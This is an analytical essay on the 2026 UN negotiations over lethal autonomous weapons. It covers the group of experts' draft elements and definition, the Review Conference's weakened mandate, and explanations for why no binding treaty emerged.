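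Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied that the terms were already in use in AI and robotics, and proposed definitions suited to LAWS. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. The definitions addressed the complaint about vagueness, but the draft still did not specify how much predictability an army would have to show beyond the word "sufficiently".

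The dispute over the second deletion was about what IHL already requires. Israel said that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeing the weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States said the prohibition duplicated another paragraph, under which states may use LAWS only in accordance with international law. These objections conflict, because a prohibition that repeats existing law cannot also require more than that law does. Austria said that the prohibition fully reflected existing law, had been in the draft for a long time and had never been a problem for any delegation before.

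The best-known account of the week comes from the Washington Post, as relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen, the Post reported that American and Russian diplomats "hammered away" at the draft for about 15 hours, behind closed doors and with the cameras off. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. By this account, the two countries removed the requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", the clause on ethical considerations, and a provision that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The December version had no such verification rule, and its nearest equivalent was the human assessment of legal obligations.

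The Korean comparison supports the Post's account of predictability and reliability, but the Post overstates the role of two governments. Israel, India and Turkey argued openly against some of the same language, and the chair had cut the paragraph on manufacture before the Thursday evening meeting.

The adopted report also changed the June version's requirement of "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" qualifies only the judgement, and Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that a machine could then exercise the control by itself. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement meant deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions, while control meant being able to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or redirecting an attack.

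### What the definition covers

On Friday afternoon, before the adoption, in den Bosch read into the record how the group understood its definition, which he called a "working characterization". The definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, according to the transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function, which a manufacturer might have evaded by presenting the autonomous mode as secondary.

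He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If an artillery unit launches a munition over a district to destroy armoured vehicles, and the software searches the area, recognises a vehicle of the right class and attacks it, the munition is a LAWS, because the soldiers chose the class but not the vehicle. If instead an officer sees a column of ten vehicles on a drone's video feed and launches a munition that can attack only that column, people have determined the group. This munition falls outside the definition, apparently even if its software picks which of the ten to hit. A munition that can do both would presumably count as a LAWS in either case, because the definition depends on what the weapon is able to do. Armies are likely to test this boundary, because "a formation that personnel have identified" could mean ten vehicles on a road or, read broadly, an armoured brigade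 spread over a valley.

Turkey then put its reservations on record. It would join the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the report reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as it was already bound. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the paragraphs described customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It denied that the references to control and human judgement set a new standard or required constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Despite the deletions, at least one passage seems to have become firmer. Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those containing "must", whereas the December version had only "should".

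The chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice of pretending that a deadline has not passed, and the group reconvened at 7.30 that evening to finish. In March he had told delegates that he did not plan to include recommendations, but the adopted report recommends that the Review Conference endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus on the group's future work.

In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria told the preparatory committee the following week that it was "quite below our expectations", complaining that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Governments that agreed on the elements still disagreed about their purpose. Austria wanted a protocol negotiated on this basis, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also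 judged the text a sufficient foundation. Russia welcomed the report too, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

### The Seventh Review Conference

Two proposals for a treaty had been made before the conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the subject, proposed two years of negotiations, with 15 days in each and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold reported at the time that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

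The fullest account of the conference is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), from his newsletter at Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and threw the meeting into disarray. A clear majority still backed Schialer's timetable early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

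Delegates then worked on the mandate in private. By Thursday evening they had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. They also argued over whether a protocol would make new law or mainly "clarify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". The table follows the wording as Løvold recorded it.

| Stage | What the group would do | What it would produce |
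|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | negotiate | a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
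| Saturday, about 2.00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Treaty supporters made the larger concession later that night, when they gave up the presumption that the instrument would be binding. By two in the morning they were trying to keep only the verb "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

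The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, also names Russia's objections as the obstacle. AP confirms the verb "elaborate", the two-year extension and the seven countries' failed proposal. Løvold is the only source for the hour-by-hour sequence. In his headline he blames the United States as much as Russia, but in his account of the last hours Russia is the one refusing particular words.

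The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. In 2021, they had told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The new mandate is more definite, because an instrument is a single document and the group now has an agreed set of elements to put into it. But the mandate does not specify whether that document will be a protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and any party can still prevent it from becoming binding.

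## Why no binding treaty emerged

Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch blame the consensus rule, under which one objection stops a decision. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at the Review Conference of November 2026, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates had to continue informally to get round its veto. The rule also favours governments that are content with no agreement, because they can wait while those that want one have to keep offering concessions. On the last night, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

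Defenders of the consensus rule answer that it produced protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and on explosive remnants of war in 2003, and that it keeps the military powers in the talks. Britain told the preparatory committee in September 2026 that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject, according to the United Nations transcript, and in den Bosch called the agreed elements evidence of the framework's value. But consensus seems to produce a treaty when the main military powers already want one. The United States had dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers, and adopted a national policy against using them, before the parties agreed to that protocol. The main military powers did not come to support a ban on landmines, and in 1996 the same rule produced only restrictions.

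Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules in 2026, so persuading Russia alone might not have been enough. A single state can block a treaty only within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October could have started their own outside it at any time.

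At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, governments choose whether to sign a non-binding commitment, and none has a veto. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed the text, according to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. The consensus rule in Geneva explains how a few governments could stop a protocol, but not why they wanted to.

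### Military advantage and the fear of cheating

One likely reason is that these governments expect to gain from the weapons. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) describes the military advantages that armed forces hope for. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam or hijack, and it reacts only after its operator has sent a command. An autonomous drone needs no constant link and responds faster, and one person can direct dozens or hundreds of them. Blinding lasers were a niche weapon that armies could give up with little loss, and other weapons could at least partly replace landmines and cluster munitions, but an army that gave up autonomy would have no substitute for its speed.

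Governments also worry that their rivals would cheat. *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has called this a "prisoner's dilemma". Each country might accept limits if everyone kept to them, but none wants to restrain its own forces and then face an enemy that has not. Compliance would also be hard to check. American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles, but nobody can tell by looking at a drone how far it depends on its operator, as Sauer points out, and a software update could change that after an inspection.

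Supporters of a treaty reply that rules can influence even governments that reject them. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, yet the production, trade and use of these mines fell sharply worldwide. Supporters also note that the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors.

It is doubtful how far this would work for autonomous weapons. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared having to fight an enemy it did not bind. Public condemnation also depends on evidence. A reporter can photograph a mine in the ground, but the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target may look just like that of a piloted one. Records of what the system detected and did would help investigators if governments shared them.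 The "traceability" requirement that delegations dropped in September 2026 would have meant keeping such records.

Sauer thinks the great powers are misjudging their own interest. Thieves can easily copy software, so a lead in autonomous weapons may not last, and opposing systems reacting to each other at machine speed could escalate a crisis before anyone intervenes.

Military interest is a plausible explanation for which states objected to a treaty. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference, and India has seen autonomy as a chance to catch up with richer armies. Military interest is a weaker explanation for the timing, because the United States changed its vote in the General Assembly from yes to no between 2024 and 2025, too quickly for a change in military interest to be the cause.

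### Autonomy as a function

Some scholars look instead at how campaigners presented the problem. The campaign against landmines had a recognisable object, photographs of people who had lost limbs, figures from field hospitals, and a simple message that mines maim civilians. Autonomy is a function rather than an object, and it causes no characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the subject sound like science fiction, which suited governments that called the talks premature.

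The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer consider the landmine campaign a poor model for banning autonomous weapons. Their paper *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* also criticises the central legal argument for a ban, that the weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Anyone who relies on this argument has to accept the weapons once they can make that distinction. Rosert and Sauer would put the objection based on human dignity first, because better sensors do not remove it.

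Sauer would also replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control, with the form of control depending on the setting. A frigate's crew could leave its guns on automatic for a short time at sea, but a tank's crew in a city would have to trigger every shell, knowing enough about the surroundings to make an informed decision. Such a rule would cover autonomous functions in any weapon, but it is much harder to express in a campaign slogan.

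As late as May 2026, The Conversation described disagreement over definitions as a central obstacle. Sauer had denied this in 2021 and suspected some governments of using the lack of a definition as an excuse for delay. The GGE agreed a definition in September 2026, but two months later the parties still refused to negotiate, so he was right at least that a definition would not be enough. His broader point also holds, because the agreed definition does not separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. The rules on use have to do that, and delegations weakened mainly those rules in the final week.

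The campaign has also changed. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for rules on meaningful human control and a prohibition on systems that target people. It counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, compared with the 26 that wanted a ban in 2018. A poorly chosen message may have slowed the campaign's efforts to win over governments, but it hardly explains why Russia and the United States still withheld their support after so many others had given theirs.

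### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty say the law already covers these weapons. They seldom defend their position in terms of military advantage. Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It also said the weapons could reduce harm. The usual argument for this, which Sauer summarises, is that a machine feels no fear or anger and has no life of its own to protect, so it will not panic or take revenge and can hold its fire until the target is clear.

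In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC accepts that international humanitarian law restricts these weapons but says it does not provide "all the answers". The ICRC adds that with new rules, manufacturers would know what to build and could avoid expensive redesigns. In September, Austria warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

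The ICRC disputes the claim that new weapons will be more humane. In the most technologically advanced wars of recent years, it has seen "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. This evidence concerns whole wars, in which the damage depends on what commanders decide to attack as well as on how the weapons find their targets. It therefore doesn't show that autonomy itself makes things worse, but it is a reason not to assume that better technology brings restraint. Russia said the benefits were already visible but gave no example.

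Governments have a real disagreement about the law, and have argued for years over whether international humanitarian law requires human involvement at all. But delegates could not agree even on the "framework protocol" discussed on the last Friday, which by Løvold's account would mainly have codified existing law. If the objectors only thought existing law was sufficient, they should have been able to accept the protocol. However, codifying the law would have meant choosing between rival readings of it, and that choice could have gone against governments that rely on the permissive reading. It is therefore difficult to separate legal conviction from military interest.

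Supporters of new rules also disagreed among themselves. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The ban on systems that target people, which the ICRC and the campaigners consider essential, was not in the draft that most states were ready to negotiate from. Even if the parties had agreed to open negotiations, they would still have had to settle these differences.

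### What armies do in the meantime

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that standards grow out of military practice as well as negotiation. As armed forces develop and use weapons that need less human involvement, the reduced involvement comes to seem normal, and diplomats accommodate it. Something similar happened in Geneva, where several governments tried early on to keep guns such as the American Phalanx out of the discussion by calling them "automatic", and the draft of December 2025 still left room to exempt them.

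Military practice is now changing quickly. Hiebert cites a warning from Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that UN negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon called for removing "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and anticipated its use in "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The AI company Anthropic, whose contract set a limit on autonomy, refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February the Pentagon barred it from military business and reached a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day. Researchers at Georgetown University found that China's army was buying prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

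Practice does not always run ahead of the law, though. According to AP, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used. Long use does not rule out a ban either, since armies had laid landmines for generations before the 1997 treaty banned them. Bode and Huelss's argument is therefore more useful for predicting what a treaty would exempt than for explaining why there is none. It also shows why delay works against the treaty's supporters, because by 2028 armed forces will own more systems that their governments want to protect.

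### Taking the treaty elsewhere

Campaigners have left the CCW before. After its parties failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate outside the UN. They could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not sign. The other participants had a treaty within 14 months. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that both campaigns left after one failed effort in the CCW, whereas the campaign on autonomous weapons had stayed for two review conferences; it has since stayed for a third.

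In a 2022 study of alternatives, Human Rights Watch considered two routes, an independent process of this kind and negotiations in the General Assembly like those on nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots thinks the choice of forum matters less than making a start, and has pointed to another route within the Convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority (now 65 parties) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

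By August 2026, 66 parties were ready to negotiate, one more than Article 8 requires to call a conference, but some of them might hesitate to force one on Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original Convention, which states adopted by consensus, so the objectors could try to use their veto again there.

Russia told the preparatory committee that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive". Governments that do not share Russia's interest in delay worry that a treaty without the main producers would cover few of the weapons. This was less of a problem for landmines, because dozens of countries had made or used them and a treaty among willing states therefore covered many of the mines. The leading developers of autonomous weapons include most of the governments that resisted binding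 rules in November.

Software spreads easily, and many countries that will be able to buy or build these weapons in ten years do not have them now. A treaty among willing states would do little about the drones over Ukraine, but it could bind those countries before their armed forces came to depend on the technology. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that some campaigners were calling for a new process before the conference had ended. Governments may move more slowly, since the new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028.

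### Verdicts on November 2026

Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to AP. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, saw "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

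The ministry described the decision as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument that would regulate the weapons' use. This is a generous reading of "elaborate", but the decision did go further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. The ICRC and the campaigners instead compared the result with the negotiations that about a hundred states had wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year without such a deal.
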